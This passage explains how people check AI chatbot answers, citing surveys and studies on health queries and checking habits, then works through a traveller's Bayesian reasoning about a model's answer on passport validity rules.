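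Checking should be among the easiest to justify for health questions, because errors can do serious harm. In *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), the American health research organisation KFF found that 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those who asked about physical health, 58% later saw a doctor or other health care provider, and 42% of those who asked about mental health later saw a mental health professional. Some may have gone for reasons other than checking the chatbot's answer, and some who didn't go may have asked about a minor problem, such as a mild cold. In a later KFF poll, from June 2026, 69% of people who used AI for health information at least monthly were confident that they could tell true information from false, compared with 51% of people who used it less often or never, but the poll didn't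 test whether they could.

Records of conversations show some of what people do, rather than what they say they do. Anthropic, which makes Claude, analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 for *The AI Fluency Index* (2026). When Claude produced something like a document or code, users gave more detailed instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts. They may have checked less because the work looked finished, or they may have tested the code or checked the document outside the chat, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

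Most of these figures measure how much people check, but the value of checking depends on which answers they check. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw no sign of the model's uncertainty did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. When people saw how uncertain the model was about its output, they reported searching the web for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones, a modest improvement in choosing which answers to check.

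### One question from start to finish

Suppose a traveller is about to pay $2,000 for a holiday that she can't cancel. Her passport will have four months left when she arrives, and she asks a language model whether the country admits visitors with passports like hers. It says yes. The table uses invented figures to show how confident she should be in that answer after each step.

| Step | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the answer is true |
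| --- | --- | --- |
| Her opinion before asking | | 40% |
| The model writes fluently | 1 | 40% |
| It says it is 95% sure | 1 | 40% |
| It says yes, and she knows its record | 3.4 | 69% |
| The answer contains no contradiction | 1.24 | 74% |
| A second model agrees | 1.5 | 81% |
| The consulate's website agrees | 5 | 95% |
| The airline agrees | 5 | 99% |

She starts at 40% because she has heard that many countries require six months. The *kind of source* matters because this model answered without searching the web, and its training text may have included little about a small country's entry rules. Its answer would be just as fluent if it were a guess. Her *default* is therefore to ask for reasons first and stay at 40% until she has one. The model's *stated confidence* isn't a reason because, according to her notes, it is about 95% whether the model is right or wrong.

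She has a record of 90 of its answers, but only 20 were about rules this obscure. It got 16 of those right, so by Laplace's rule she expects it to be right 17 times in 22, or 77%. If it is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 17/5, or 3.4.

Next she judges the *content* and finds no contradiction, which has a ratio of 99/80 on the figures used earlier. She doesn't count how plausible the answer sounds separately, because her 40% already covers that. She had asked the question without revealing which answer she hoped for, so the model had less information it could use to flatter her.

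*Asking elsewhere* is an easy first step. A second model agrees, but the two probably share many errors, so she gives its agreement a ratio of only 1.5, as in the earlier example of a source that copies half the time. The answer still has a 19% chance of being false.

Now she has to *decide whether to check further*. Looking up the rule on the consulate's website would take about $15 worth of her time and catch 80% of errors, so it would save her about $300 on average. But the website is down, and the price will rise by $100 tomorrow. Booking tonight would save her at most $100, but her expected loss would be about $380, so she *suspends judgement* and waits.

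In the morning, the website confirms that four months is enough. If it never contradicts a true answer and would have exposed 80% of false ones, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.2, or 5. The remaining chance of error is about 4.5%, so another check would save about $73 on average, more than the $15 it costs. She calls the airline, which also says yes. If this call would have caught 80% of the errors that got past the website, the chance of error is now about 0.9%. A third check would save only about as much as it costs, $15, so she can stop and book.

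Finally, she adds the answer to her notes. The model has now got 17 of 21 such questions right, so she raises her estimate of the chance that it gets the next one right from 77% to 78%.
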